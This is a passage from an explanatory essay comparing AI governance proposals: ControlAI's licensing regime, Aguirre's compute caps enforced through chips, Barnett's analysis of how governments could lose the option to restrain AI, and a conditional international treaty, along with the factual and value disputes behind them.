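For another group of critics, slowing down isn't enough because some systems should never exist. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The campaign group ControlAI sets out a broader scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Each country would have a regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

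- for training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP,
- for running a data centre that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second,
- for building an application on a licensed model.

A data centre at the second threshold would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to perform the 10^25 FLOP set by the first. The regulator would therefore know about a facility well before it could finish a large training run by itself.

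ControlAI adds prohibitions that would apply regardless of how much computation a model used. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment, or improve other AI systems. They also could not build or use a system without a safety case for its dangerous capabilities. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licences and its models, and face prosecution.

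The weakness of ControlAI's scheme is that nobody has an agreed test for whether a system surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and if the test comes after training, the forbidden model already exists. The ban on AI improving AI is easier to apply, but it would outlaw something that Amodei says has already begun across the industry. National regulators also can't bind countries that choose not to have one, so the scheme would need an international agreement before it could be sufficient.

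In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output, and of 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a system runs. He would enforce these caps through chips, which could report their location, connect only to chips on an approved list, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. Only a handful of companies would need to cooperate, because so few make the relevant hardware.

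His premise is that nobody could control a superintelligence, but that large amounts of computing power, like enriched uranium, are scarce enough to control instead. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They say that nuclear controls were partly enforceable because uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, and that AI has no equivalent.

Both are partly right, but at different times. Training a frontier model still takes a huge number of chips, but a fixed cap would become less effective as training gets more efficient, as the thresholds in current laws do. Aguirre accepts that the caps would have to tighten or might become irrelevant, and calls them far from a full solution. He also says the United States and China must each first decide not to build superintelligence.

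### How governments could lose the choice

A government that isn't ready to impose a ban might still want to keep the option. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines what could remove that option, starting from a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under the treaty, states would prohibit training above a compute threshold and move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, and check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

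The treaty concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to police than running one. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run a copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A state that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Barnett concludes that governments have to act before anyone trains such a model. The definition of "dangerous" is broad and includes a model that could do much of the work of building a more dangerous one.

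*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways to lose control, from smuggled chips to a war between the United States and China. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the release of a dangerous model. It rates another six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. These problems also make each other worse. If training takes less compute, for example, smaller hidden groups of chips become dangerous.

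Invented figures show what the argument implies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that in five years governments will want to restrain AI, and a 10% chance each year that they lose the ability. If the two are independent, the chance that they will want to act and be unable to is

0.3 × (1 − 0.9^5) ≈ 12%.

If early measures halved the yearly chance of losing the ability, this would fall to about 7%. Someone who thinks governments are unlikely ever to need to act would estimate a much smaller benefit, and might not think it justifies the measures.

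Barnett recommends finding out where existing chips are, keeping chip production in few places, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China, though these measures would not stop AI development.

A sceptic can object that the argument gives governments no way to judge when they have done enough. Barnett says that no clear sign will come before the point of no return, and infers that governments should act early, but someone could say the same about many technologies that turned out to be harmless. The reply is that the first steps are a small burden compared with what they protect. That is plausible for incident reporting, but less so for the advice to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, which would make those buyers depend on large cloud companies.

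The treaty could also fail after states signed it, since they would have to let rivals inspect sensitive sites and might have to threaten force against a state that cheated. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent shows that rivals can agree to inspections, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors would find AI chips, which are easier to hide than missile silos, or research that a few people can do on a computer.

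### A treaty with a condition

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a less strict approach that would let developers train above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of the model, the company's security and its management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposal combines licensing, audits and compute rules, as national laws do, but adds international oversight and the power to pause development.

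Even agreeing on the threshold would be hard. In the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the thresholds at which regulation would start range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a limit that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded in 2024.

The condition is a bigger problem, because institutes would depend on the same immature tests as national officials. Righetti, a researcher the review discusses, suggests tests that would clearly persuade officials to act, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil, whom the review also discusses, want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The burden of proof matters as much here as for a national licence, because if developers had to prove safety and couldn't, the treaty would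 work much like MIRI's ban.

### Facts and acceptable risk

Several of these disputes would shrink if people knew more.

| Question of fact | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Would a year or two of extra research make alignment reliable? | Pacing might be enough | Only a longer halt would help |
| Can defenders keep up once dangerous abilities are widespread? | Resilience can do most of the work | Restrictions have to last |
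| Can states check each other's AI training? | A treaty could hold | National rules and defences matter more |

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Barnett about restrictions, but all three expect powerful models to become cheaper to build. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions will fail and that governments should prepare for widespread access, while Barnett concludes that governments should set up restrictions before it is too late. They differ over whether society could cope with the spread of these models, which is the second question in the table.

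Other disagreements would survive perfect information. Suppose everyone accepted that a ten-year halt would cost 10 million lives through delayed medical progress, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the halt saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points.

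Someone who also cares about future generations would accept the halt for a much smaller reduction, though a person who gives more weight to patients who would certainly die than to a small chance of a larger disaster might demand a bigger reduction.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. They say a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A supporter of a ban could answer that developing superintelligence also imposes a risk on people who reasonably reject it and haven't consented to it. This is a disagreement about which side has to justify itself, and more alignment research won't settle it.

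The two camps can still support some of the same laws, because Barnett, like Narayanan and Kapoor, favours incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more openness from developers. They would disagree about the advice to keep AI chips away from small buyers, since Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available for defence.
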